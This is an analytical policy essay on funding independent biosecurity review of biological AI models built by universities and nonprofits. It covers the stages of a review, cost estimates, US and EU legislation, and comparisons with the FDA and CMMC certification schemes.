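# Who should pay for independent safety review of biological AI models built by universities and nonprofits

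## Who builds biological AI models and what a review involves

Biological AI models are machine-learning systems trained mainly on biological data, such as protein sequences, genomes and molecular structures. Scientists use them to predict how proteins fold, judge whether a mutation is likely to cause disease and design new molecules. Some of these abilities could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, so biosecurity specialists have proposed third-party review of certain models before release. In such a review, an outside organization assesses the model's potential for misuse. No country appears to require this of academic biological models. If one did, someone would have to pay the reviewer, and many of the developers are university laboratories and nonprofit institutes with no sales revenue.

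### What the models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington and its collaborators, generates new shapes. The developers took a network that already predicted protein structures and retrained it to recover structures that had been scrambled with random noise. Starting from pure noise, the finished model produces a plausible new protein step by step, and a user can steer it, for instance towards a protein that binds to a chosen target. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* introduced the method and reported the results of making and testing hundreds of designs in the laboratory. One of them, a protein that binds to part of the influenza virus, had almost exactly the structure the model had designed.

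Evo 2 is an AI model of DNA built by the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, with the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities. In *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant, Ku and colleagues (2026) trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life to predict the next letter from the ones before it, much as a chatbot is trained on text. A model that does this well has learned a good deal about which sequences living things tolerate. Researchers can therefore compare how probable it rates a normal gene and a mutated copy, and treat a large gap as a sign that the mutation is harmful. After further training on thousands of related genomes, Evo 2 also generated complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Researchers tested 285 of these designs and 16 worked, according to Arc Institute's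 *Evo 2*, a progress report from March 2026.

Companies also build these models and tend to keep the best ones private. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a London drug-discovery firm owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced IsoDDE, a system that predicts how proteins interact with potential drugs. Scientific American reported that the system is proprietary and that the company's 27-page technical report gives little idea of how to reproduce it.

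### Who builds them, and how many assess the risks

Most of what is known about the field as a whole comes from a 2026 survey by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, commissioned it. Epoch AI searched three databases of scientific papers for biology-related models released since September 2024 and found roughly 34,000 candidates. One language model screened the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and another recorded each model's type, training data, openness and any safety information its developers reported. The final list had 1,196 models. Staff manually annotated 72 that they classed as notable, for reasons such as publication in *Nature* or *Science*, more than 100 citations or a prominent research group. They relied on the AI annotation for the other 1,124, but checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard.

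Universities produce the vast majority of the models on the list, ahead of research institutes and companies, but companies are far more prominent among the 72 notable ones. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the most influential models tend to come from industry. That may be right, but the list also includes frontier chatbots such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which companies make. The published percentages suggest there are about 22 chatbots on the list. If all of them count as notable, which seems likely, they make up close to a third of the notable group. This weakens the survey as evidence that companies lead in *biological* models. The survey also has gaps that could understate companies' role. Institutional data cover only about 72% of the entries, and a search of published papers will miss most of what drug companies build for their own use.

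The chatbots affect the safety figures even more. Epoch AI counted a risk assessment only where developers described a formal pre-release process, such as threat modelling or consultation with biosecurity experts. An evaluation had to test whether the model could do something risky. A statement that the benefits outweigh the risks counted as neither.

| Practice documented by the developer | All 1,196 models | Chatbots' share of those | Models other than chatbots |
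| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment before release | 2.5% | 60% | about 1% |
| Risk-related evaluation before release | 2.3% | 68% | a little under 1% |
| Any safeguard | 3.2% | over half | 1.4% |

Epoch AI published the 1.4% figure. The two figures above it in the last column are calculated from Epoch AI's other numbers, and correspond to about a dozen models with a risk assessment and about nine with an evaluation. Evo 2 is one of the few models with both.

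These counts include only what developers wrote down. A laboratory that consulted a biosecurity expert and never mentioned it would count as having done nothing, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher. A low rate also doesn't show that the models are dangerous, since many of them may have no plausible route to serious harm. The job of a review is to find out what a model enables people to do. Aharony (2026) points out in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* that a catalogue can record a model's size, openness and reported safeguards without revealing this.

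### Where the money comes from

An academic model usually has many small backers. The acknowledgements for RFdiffusion list more than twenty grants, gifts and fellowships. Federal money came from the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and two defence agencies, among others, and the state of Washington contributed from its general operating fund. The Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy gave grants, Microsoft and the drug company Amgen gave gifts, and Microsoft and Amazon donated cloud computing. Most entries include the initials of the researchers the money supported. Later versions have had a similar mix of funders. *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025), the Institute for Protein Design's announcement of the newest version, lists philanthropies, a company and a federal agency.

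Evo 2 depended on a very large in-kind contribution from NVIDIA, which gave the project's scientists access to 2,000 H100 processors. The Arc Institute funds its core investigators for renewable eight-year terms, which is unusually secure by academic standards. But a laboratory can't pay an outside reviewer with processor time, and it mostly can't use a named postdoc's fellowship either. A laboratory can therefore have trained an expensive model and still have very little money it is free to spend on other things.

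Releasing a model brings in no money either. The Baker Lab made RFdiffusion free for both non-profit and for-profit use, so a drug company that builds a product on it owes no licence fee. The Arc Institute published Evo 2's training data, code and weights (the numerical parameters), which anyone can download, run and alter. Users have downloaded the Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times from the sharing site Hugging Face alone, without paying a fee. The institute can hardly start charging now, because copies are free elsewhere. The developers do get scientific credit, which helps with the next grant application. The Evo 2 preprint, for example, had over 200 citations within about a year. Isomorphic Labs, by contrast, has investors who expect its model to make money. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) reported that the company raised $2.1 billion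 from investors in May 2026.

### The stages of a review

Nobody has settled how a review of a biological model should run. Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a US House subcommittee in December 2025 that experts had no comprehensive shared understanding of which capabilities pose serious risks or how to test for them (Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). Earlier that year, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues noted in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that no one had yet published a third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. Evo 2's developers tested their own model with expert help, and Pannu is among its authors, but that was a self-assessment. A full review that combines the existing proposals would have six parts, though most models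 would go through only the first.

That first part is triage, a short check that decides which models need a fuller review. It could probably be little more than a questionnaire about the training data, the purpose and the release plan. In 2024 Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, in *AI and biosecurity*, suggested two ways for a model to qualify for the fuller review. One is training with more than 10^26 computing operations on very large amounts of biological data, which is about a hundred times the computing used in the largest biological training run in Epoch AI's survey. The other is training with less computing on especially sensitive data that few people can get, such as new measurements linking viral genes to the capacity for pandemic spread. At present, nearly every model that qualified would do so because of its data. That may be for the best, since Aharony notes that larger biological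 models don't consistently outperform smaller ones. Another possible starting point is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit. It sorts tools by level of risk to decide who should be able to use them, and a reviewer could use a similar sorting to decide which ones to examine.

If triage flags a model, the reviewer runs computer-based tests for capabilities of concern, meaning those that would help someone cause large-scale harm. Pannu and colleagues adapted their list of capabilities from existing US rules on risky life-science research. Typical questions are whether a model could plausibly help make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. They advise against testing for a list of named pathogens, because biotechnology can move traits between organisms and a list gives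 false comfort about anything it omits. They would also look first at agents that spread from host to host, reasoning that outbreaks of other agents limit themselves. They judged that, by 2025, researchers had fully demonstrated only one of the example capabilities.

The test depends on the type of model. Evaluators can ask a chatbot exam questions, but a genome model cannot answer them, so it needs a computational task with a measurable result. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. To check whether this had worked, they used ProteinGym, an existing public benchmark of how well models predict the effects of mutations. Arc Institute says the exclusion worked. It reports that the model was weaker on human viruses and that its output for dangerous viral proteins was "effectively random".

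A low score helps to rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to it and the evaluators made a proper effort to draw it out, as NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) warns. Otherwise the score may reflect a poor test. A high score is not enough to establish a risk, because capability is only one part of it. Someone also has to specify who might misuse the model, under what conditions and by what route, and then show that the model removes an obstacle on that route. If the main obstacle is laboratory skill or access to materials, a better design tool may change little. Making these assessments takes expert judgement. Pannu and colleagues prefer tests that rely on such judgement as little as possible, because automated scores are easier to standardise. That preference is compatible with using experts to interpret the measurements, as long as their judgement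 doesn't replace them.

Computer tests can't always settle the question, because scientists generally have to make a newly designed protein or genome to find out whether it works. Making a dangerous one would create the hazard that the review exists to prevent, so reviewers can test the same skill on a harmless stand-in. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of checking whether a future AI-run laboratory could build a benign microbe from scratch, as a proxy for building a harmful one. The bacteriophage work with Evo 2 was research and not a safety test, but it shows what laboratory evidence adds, since nobody could have worked out its success rate of about 6% from the sequences alone. Laboratory work is slow and needs specialist staff, so it makes sense only where computer tests have raised a concern that they can't resolve.

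The reviewer then writes a report. NTI is developing a shared template for evaluations, with fields for the objective, the exact system tested, the procedure, the results, the assumptions and uncertainties, and the decision that the findings are meant to inform. The exact system matters because changing a model's settings or adding tools can change its score. Some of the report may have to stay confidential, since a precise account of a model's harmful capabilities would help someone who wants to misuse it. Epoch AI faced a milder form of this problem and removed the safeguard data from its public database, offering it on request to people with a legitimate interest.

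A review also goes out of date. The first version of Evo, like Evo 2, was trained without data on viruses that infect complex organisms, and its developers published the weights. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks other scientists had retrained it on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses were benign, but the episode showed how easily an outsider can undo such a precaution. A developer can submit its own next version for another review, but not a stranger's modification, and it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Reviewers of an open model therefore have to anticipate, before its release, what retraining could restore. The tests also need updating, and in her testimony Pannu recommended reassessing the list of worrying capabilities at least every six months.

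### Who pays, who chooses and who acts

There are four main ways to pay for independent safety review. Under developer-pays, the developer hires an evaluator and pays it directly. Under government-funded review, public appropriations pay for the work, whether officials do it themselves or buy it from outside evaluators. Under funder-mandated review, a research funder makes review a condition of its grant, which may or may not cover the cost. Under a user fee, a public authority charges the organisations it reviews to recover its review costs (the "users" are the developers, not the people who run the model).

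Who pays for a review, who picks the reviewer and who decides what happens afterwards are separate choices. For example, a university could pay while a public authority assigns the reviewer from a list of accredited evaluators, which are private or nonprofit bodies that the authority has approved. Or a government could pay and let the university choose from the same list.

Sometimes the same body pays for evaluations and chooses who develops them. In February 2026 the European Commission's AI Office selected a consortium to develop biological threat evaluations with public money, in support of the EU's AI Act. The consortium includes the nonprofit SecureBio (2026), which had an earlier contract with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The European arrangement does little for academic biology, though, because the Act exempts models used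 exclusively for scientific research, as Pannu and colleagues note.

At present, it is mostly the developer who acts on a review's findings. Companies that test their chatbots use the results when they decide whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict access or change their release plans, according to NTI. Bloomfield and colleagues would give officials that power over the riskiest biological models. Officials could require limits on access but would start from a presumption in favour of openness. A funder that made review a condition of its grants could withhold money until the laboratory dealt with the findings.

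## What reviews would cost and how many models need one

Published prices for independent reviews of academic biological models are hard to find. The closest public contracts and studies are mostly about chatbots. They give a rough idea of what a computer-based review might cost, but very little idea of what a laboratory study would. The missing laboratory costs matter more because they could easily make up most of the total.

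### Prices for similar work

At least one funder already does something like the triage stage. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has a form for applicants whose projects involve building an AI tool (CEPI, 2026). Applicants describe the tool and its safeguards, then score it from 1 to 4 on questions such as whether it would help an expert do harm more easily than existing tools do, and whether it lowers the barrier for a non-expert. They must also justify any plan to release the tool openly. CEPI's biosecurity team and one of its scientists then sign off on an outcome, which can be acceptance, rejection, a request for more information or a closer review. If the risk seems high or uncertain, CEPI may require a third-party evaluation.

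CEPI doesn't say what its triage costs. If its two reviewers spent a total of 20 hours on a model, at an assumed $100 an hour, triage would cost $2,000. That is probably more than an obviously harmless model needs, but it may be too little for a borderline one, because applicants supply the scores and the reviewers have to decide whether to believe them.

The clearest price for the computer-based stage comes from a British contract. In October 2025 the UK's science and technology department, DSIT (2025), awarded £63,542.92 before tax (roughly $85,000 at the time) to SaferAI, a small French organisation. SaferAI was to review the risk assessment methods of AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, so the work didn't include testing a model. DSIT had decided that for technical reasons nobody else could do the work, and it received only one bid, so there was no competition to keep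 the price down. Still, the contract suggests that a modest expert assessment costs tens of thousands of dollars.

Running existing tests can be quick. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 and ran its own biology evaluations on both. That week doesn't include the time spent writing the evaluations, and a reviewer of a genome or protein model would usually have to adapt some tests first. At $100 an hour, $75,000 pays for 750 hours, or two people for a little over nine weeks. That looks like enough to adapt existing tests, run them and write a report, but probably not to develop tests for an unfamiliar kind of model.

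The European AI Office has paid for test development on a larger scale. In 2025 it invited bids, in six lots, for help assessing general-purpose AI models. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* put the total at €9.08 million, while *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing on the Romanian procurement site licitatia.ro, put it at €9.33 million. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post by an adviser on EU procurement, valued the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats at €1.8 million. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), an announcement by the leader of the consortium that won this lot, lists three members and three subcontractors and says the work will run for three years, which comes to €600,000 a year for six organisations to cover all four kinds of threat.

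That sum covers work the Commission has to buy however many models it tests, so dividing it by a number of models would not give a price per review. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice lists tasks including risk workshops, new evaluations that stay private to the Commission, a standard reporting template and regular briefings. Most of these are needed whether the Commission tests two models or twenty. Only the on-demand work varies with the number of models, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous output, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help. SecureBio's announcement gives no figure for its share of the contract or for its earlier award from CAISI.

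Some of the smaller costs of building a test are public. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) wrote three tasks to measure whether chatbots equipped with software tools can do practical molecular biology. For comparison, they paid biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience $200 for each finished task. The 34 attempts in their analysis would come to $6,800 for about 175 hours of work, or around $40 an hour, which is cheap for this kind of expertise. The $6,800 excludes the salaries of the people who designed the tasks and the grading, which were probably the larger expense.

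There is hardly any evidence on what laboratory work would cost. Liu and colleagues also ran three experiments in which a chatbot wrote the code for a robot to join harmless pieces of DNA. All three succeeded, using a commercial kit and one person's help. The paper gives no cost, but it was presumably a small fraction of the cost of finding out whether a model's new proteins or genomes work, which can require making and testing hundreds of designs. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that designing a new virus and testing its virulence would be too dangerous and too costly, but doesn't estimate the cost. A figure of $1 million for a study on a safe stand-in is therefore a guess. It would pay three people for a year at $100 an hour and leave $400,000 for materials, equipment and laboratory space.

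### How many models would go past triage

The Global Risk Index is the most systematic attempt so far to sort these models by risk. The research organisation RAND produced it with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It covers 57 state-of-the-art tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the assessors rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing case-by-case follow-up). The other 29 needed no immediate action.

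The 23% is a share of 57 tools chosen partly for being advanced, so it can't be read as the share of all biological AI models that are dangerous. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) identified 1,131 tools in eight categories, 890 through a literature search and the rest by asking experts and running targeted searches. The team shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities, then picked 57 of those to cover a range of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.

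The assessors combined a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability, so a tool that anyone can download scores higher than an equally capable one behind a login. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that 61.5% of the high-risk tools, or 8 of the 13, were fully open source. That is a concern, but the share is high partly because the scoring counts availability.

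The selection figures give rough bounds. At least 13 of the 1,131 tools (1.1%) would rate Red. If the whole shortlist were as risky as the 57 finalists, and nothing outside it were Red, about 84 tools (7.4%) would rate Red. Including Amber tools, the range is 2.5% to 16%. These bounds assume that future models will resemble the ones the team found, and that triage would flag roughly the same tools as the Index did. A reasonable guess is that 5% of models would go on to a computer-based review, though 15% wouldn't be surprising.

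Outsiders can't narrow the range much because the Index doesn't name its finalists. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in the hackathon paper *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, think the omission is deliberate, to avoid pointing people towards dangerous tools. Without the names, they had to assemble a substitute list from Epoch AI's data before they could study how governments oversee such tools.

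A Red rating isn't the result of a full review, either. Zakaria presents the Index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment and recommends urgently testing the priority ones.

RAND is now developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it intends to update continuously. It plans to find new tools with automated web searches and screen their technical descriptions with a specialised language model, then have experts review the tools that look most worrying. It will publish summaries and give trusted government users more detailed assessments. If this works, it could make triage much cheaper than $2,000 a model. But web searches will mostly find tools that developers have already described in public and often released, which is late for a check meant to come before release. RAND also plans a calculator that estimates risk from a model's characteristics and its developer's release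 plans. Developers could use it before release, although RAND says it won't function as a safety certificate.

Halstead recommends that governments start with a similar exercise, regularly reviewing published evidence on released models before deciding whether to order tests. This avoids the expense of experiments and doesn't create new dangerous knowledge, but it can only pick up capabilities that someone has already written about.

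### The annual bill

The yearly cost of a review scheme is roughly:

**annual cost = N × (c1 + p2·c2 + p3·c3)**

Here N is the number of models a year, and c1, c2 and c3 are the costs of triage, a computer-based review and a laboratory review. The fractions of *all* models that reach the second and third stages are p2 and p3. If p2 is 5% and p3 is 1%, one in five of the models that get a computer-based review also gets a laboratory review.

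As an illustration, take 800 models a year, the prices above and those two shares:

- Triage of 800 models at $2,000 each costs $1.6 million.
- Computer-based review of 40 models at $75,000 each costs $3.0 million.
- Laboratory review of 8 models at $1 million each costs $8.0 million.

The total for 800 models a year is $12.6 million, or $15,750 a model. The figure of 800 is a rounded annual rate from Epoch AI's count of 1,196 models released worldwide over about a year and a half. Zakaria's team found tools from 76 countries, so no single government or regulator would have to cover the full cost. The annual number of models will probably exceed 800 in future, because Zakaria reports rapid growth in every category of tool.

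The cost of a review would vary widely around the $15,750 average. Of the models, 760 would need only triage, at $2,000 each. Another 32 would cost $77,000 each to review, which is little compared with the cost of the largest biological training runs but more than some small models cost to train. The remaining 8 would cost almost $1.1 million each and account for 68% of the total. The total therefore depends heavily on the two numbers with the least evidence behind them, the share of models that need laboratory work and the price of that work. The table shows the total for other values of both, with everything else unchanged.

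| Models sent for laboratory review | $250,000 each | $1 million each | $3 million each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $4.6m | $4.6m | $4.6m |
| 0.25% (2 a year) | $5.1m | $6.6m | $10.6m |
| 1% (8 a year) | $6.6m | $12.6m | $28.6m |
| 3% (24 a year) | $10.6m | $28.6m | $76.6m |

The other inputs affect the total cost less. Doubling the price of triage adds $1.6 million. Raising the share of models that get a computer-based review from 5% to 16%, the top of the Index's range, adds $6.6 million. Applying the Index's 23% to all 800 models would be a mistake, and would give an estimate of about 180 computer-based reviews costing nearly $14 million.

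Spending more on the computer-based stage can therefore save money by avoiding laboratory studies. Suppose reviewers spent $150,000 on each of the 40 flagged models instead of $75,000, and the better tests settled the question for half of the models that would otherwise have gone to the laboratory. The extra testing would cost $3 million and save $4 million. If Halstead is right that laboratory testing is usually too dangerous to be worth attempting, the scheme would cost $4.6 million a year, or $5,750 a model, but some of the most serious questions would go unanswered.

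The formula omits the fixed cost of creating the tests. Judging by the European contract, one set covering general-purpose models costs about €600,000 a year. Biological models are more varied, and if each of the Index's eight categories needed its own set at that price, the tests would cost €4.8 million a year, not counting the reviews themselves. The real figure is likely to be lower, because the categories overlap and evaluators can reuse public benchmarks. But a small national scheme would pay about as much for tests as a large one, which is a reason for countries to share them.

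### Preparation time and repeat reviews

Reviews also take up the developer's time. CEPI's applicants have to explain how they filtered the training data, who will have access to the tool, what safety testing they have done or plan to do, and whether the project involves laboratory work. They justify each of their risk scores in writing, and the lead scientist signs the form. For a fuller review, the developer would also have to get the model running on the evaluator's computers and answer questions about it.

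Suppose this takes 8 hours for triage, another 80 for a computer-based review and another 200 for a laboratory review, with researchers' time costing $75 an hour. Across the 800 models, that comes to $840,000 and adds about 7% to the bill. More than half of that is for the 760 models that never go past triage. So a long questionnaire could be a nuisance for the whole field even if nearly all the reviewers' fees were for a handful of models.

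Repeat reviews could add to the cost, although the 800 already includes some of them, because Epoch AI counts new versions and adaptations as separate models if their developers describe them in a paper. About one in five models on its list (253 of 1,196) is a fine-tuned version of an existing one, and 58 of those start from a single family of protein models, ESM-2. Letting all fine-tuned versions rely on the original model's triage would save only about $340,000 a year, and it would be risky, as the retraining of the first Evo showed. It would be safer to skip triage only if the new training data raised no concern, which a developer could state in a line or two.

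Other models would need retesting because something else has changed. CEPI requires its grantees to report changes in a tool's assessed risk, and Pannu's proposal to update the list of worrying capabilities every six months could make earlier results out of date. If evaluators retested each year's 40 flagged models twice, at half the original price, that would add $3.0 million. Retesting and the developers' time would bring the total to about $16.4 million, and the retesting cost would grow every year as flagged models accumulated.

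That is probably more retesting than makes sense. A new result is most useful when the developer still controls access to the model, but only 3.8% of the models on Epoch AI's list are available solely through an interface the developer could restrict.

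## The case for charging the developer

Charging the developer follows a principle used in pollution control, where a factory pays for tests of its own waste water. A developer chooses the training data and decides whether to publish the weights. If those choices make a review necessary, it seems unfair to charge taxpayers, who had no part in them.

Paying also gives the developer a reason to avoid risks it doesn't need to take. Suppose training a protein model on data about human viruses would trigger a computer-based review at the assumed price of $75,000. A laboratory that needs the data for vaccine design might go ahead anyway, but one that planned to include the data only because it was easy to download would probably leave it out. If the government paid for the review, the second laboratory would have no financial reason to reconsider.

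The other arguments are practical. A legislature that pays for reviews sets the budget in advance, so a sudden rise in the number of models creates a queue. When developers pay, funding rises in proportion to the number of models, and evaluators can hire more staff. Reviews can also start without waiting for an appropriation.

### How well the argument fits academic models

The incentive works best when the developer sells the model. A company can weigh the price of a review against what customers will pay, which is a rough measure of the model's value. A laboratory that gives its model away receives very little of that value, so a $75,000 bill could stop a model worth far more than that to other scientists. An economist would normally want to charge for the risk and subsidise the benefit, but a review bill only charges for the risk.

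The charge also reflects risk poorly, because a flagged model that turns out to be harmless costs as much to review as a dangerous one. A developer who must pay for a fuller review has a reason to understate the risks at triage. Applicants to the vaccine funder CEPI score their own tools, and a laboratory might give its tool a lower risk score if a high one cost it $75,000. Random checks on the answers would help, but they would also need funding.

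I'd expect capacity to grow with demand, but there may not be much demand.

In the earlier illustration of 800 models a year worldwide, 40 needed a computer-based review of about 750 hours each. That is 30,000 hours, or roughly 17 full-time jobs, spread over several quite different kinds of model. A market that small might support only one or two evaluators for each kind, which would leave little competition to hold prices down.

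### Support for charging AI companies

Charging developers for safety review has serious support in the United States, but that support concerns companies that build general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Only the Illinois law requires third-party audits, according to a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). OpenAI has proposed writing all three laws into federal law and barring the states from adding their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI therefore seems willing to accept compulsory audits, though possibly in exchange for a single set of rules.

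There seems to be no prominent proposal to charge university laboratories in the same way. The clearest model for one is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill about companies. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The bill grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Under the draft, every developer that had more than $500 million in revenue and built the most advanced models would have had to retain a licensed private verifier, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July bill replaced that single threshold with tiers. Every tier requires a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the financial tests cover the previous three years.

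| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None required |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own published safety framework. The company hires the auditor and may pay for the work, but no payment can depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These terms address the most obvious conflicts of interest, though an auditor might still want to please a client that could hire it again.

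The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It must report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The government can also order an extra assessment to check earlier findings.

The bill says little about how these verifiers would be paid. Section 5 requires a very large developer to "retain" one, which suggests that the developer pays, but it sets no price and doesn't repeat the ban on tying payment to results. Officials would write the rules on conflicts of interest, which may well include that ban, though the bill doesn't guarantee it. Verifiers would also have to report where their money comes from.

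Two other provisions affect cost. The first shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model they assessed, except when wilful misconduct results in death or serious injury. This should make reviews cheaper, since verifiers would need less insurance, but it also removes one reason to be careful. The second delays the assessment duty until a year after the government licenses the first verifier with room for a client. Congress's audit office would then report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are, which suggests the sponsors aren't assuming that a good market will develop.

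Charging developers can keep the cost of individual reviews off the public budget, but supervising the verifiers would still require public money or another charge. Officials would have to license verifiers, read their reports and withdraw licences when necessary. The June draft authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISI, which was to handle licensing along with many other duties. It also let CAISI charge fees to verifiers and large developers. The FRONTIER Act gives the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and authorises no specific sum. Its only fee pays for a register of large developers.

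People who work on auditing seem to think the July version is an improvement. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases but said the text still needed work. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracking page, listed three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action since the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

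### Why the bill misses academic models

A typical protein or genome model falls outside the bill for several reasons. It isn't general-purpose, since the definition requires broad training data, general output and a wide range of uses. Evo 2's training data might count as broad, but the model wouldn't meet the computing power threshold, since even the largest biological training run in Epoch AI's survey fell far short of it.

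The financial tests would exclude universities from the audit even if their models qualified. Many universities take in more than $50 million over three years, but hardly any could have spent $1 billion on AI development. This exclusion is deliberate. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of the sponsors, Scott Franklin, as saying the bill focuses only on a "handful of companies".

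Officials couldn't fix the gap by regulation either, because the bill lets them raise the thresholds but not lower them. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal for biological models also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, but adds a separate test for models trained on especially sensitive data. Congress would have to add a similar test to the bill and drop the spending test. The bill would then cover the right models, but many of their developers couldn't pay as easily as the companies it was written for.

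The bill might cover one academic case. Because it counts the computing used for the original model as well as any later fine-tuning, a university that adapted a very large open-weight chatbot for biology could arguably qualify as a frontier developer. The university would then have to publish a report on the model's risks and disclose serious incidents, but it still wouldn't need an outside audit.

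States could probably still require reviews of smaller biological models and decide who pays. The bill bars new state rules on third-party review of "catastrophic risk", but it defines that term as a risk from a frontier model. A court might read the bill less literally and apply the ban to smaller models too, since the ban protects developers of any AI model.

### Two existing schemes

Other fields have more experience with accredited private reviewers who are paid by the companies they review. Since the late 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let makers of many low- and moderate-risk medical devices apply through such a reviewer instead of directly to the agency. The manufacturer picks a reviewer from an approved list, negotiates a price and avoids the FDA's application fee. The reviewer recommends a decision, and the FDA has 30 days to make the final decision.

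Few manufacturers have chosen this route, partly because FDA staff often repeated the reviewers' work. A company could pay for a private review and still wait for a public one. In a 2017 agreement with industry, the FDA promised to stop routinely repeating reviews. Small companies also have less to gain, because the FDA discounts its own fee for them. Low take-up of an optional scheme doesn't show that a compulsory one would fail. But if officials didn't trust the evaluators of biological models and repeated their tests, charging developers would save much less time and public money.

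The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is compulsory, including for universities. An organisation that handles certain sensitive but unclassified information under a defence contract must meet a set of security requirements, and many such contracts require a certificate from an accredited private assessor every three years. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that certification would cost a small organisation about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. Those figures include staff time and yearly confirmations but exclude the security measures themselves, which the department said contractors already had to have.

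That cost is similar to the $77,000 assumed for triage and a computer-based review of one biological model, but a university can spread it across all its sensitive defence work by keeping that work on one secure network with a single certificate. Fundamental research meant for open publication generally needs no certificate. Each flagged model, however, needs its own biosecurity review, so a university with three would pay three times. It might save some money on triage if an evaluator approved the university's own process for checking models, much as a CMMC assessor approves a network.

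The department also took six years to start putting CMMC requirements into contracts, from the 2019 announcement to November 2025. It at first planned outside assessments for all its contractors, but after complaints about the cost, particularly for small businesses, it decided in 2021 to let many contractors assess themselves. A scheme that needs no appropriation can still face political opposition, because the organisations that have to pay will object.

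### Can a laboratory without revenue pay?

The main objection to charging academic developers is that their laboratories have no money for review. This objection is weak for triage, since most laboratories could find the $2,000 it costs. It is stronger for a computer-based review, which costs $77,000. For a laboratory with $500,000 a year in grants, that is about 15% of its income, and little of that income is free to spend. Reviewing a model that also needed laboratory tests would cost almost $1.1 million, more than two years of the same laboratory's income.

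One reply is that the university is the developer, and universities have far more money than any one laboratory. They already pay for other kinds of compliance, and CMMC suggests that they will accept a six-figure bill when they need a certificate to win defence contracts. But an open model brings in no contract, so a university asked to pay $77,000 for a review might reasonably tell the laboratory not to release the model. Charging the review to a research grant would avoid this, but then the funder would be paying.

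Another reply is to scale the payment to what the developer can afford. If developers paid at most $10,000 for each of the 40 flagged models, they would contribute no more than $400,000, less than 4% of the $11 million cost of computer-based and laboratory reviews. A private evaluator can't absorb the rest, so it would have to come from public money or higher charges on companies, and a public authority would probably have to collect and distribute it. Scaled payment may be a good idea, but at that level it hardly counts as making the developer pay for review.

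Deferring payment until a model makes money has a similar problem. If one flagged model in twenty eventually earned anything, its developer would have to repay the cost of twenty computer-based reviews, or $1.5 million before interest, for the scheme to break even. Someone would also have to lend the money in the meantime. Many academic models, like the freely licensed RFdiffusion, will never earn revenue for their developers, however useful they are to industry. Deferral makes more sense for a laboratory that plans to sell commercial licences or start a company.

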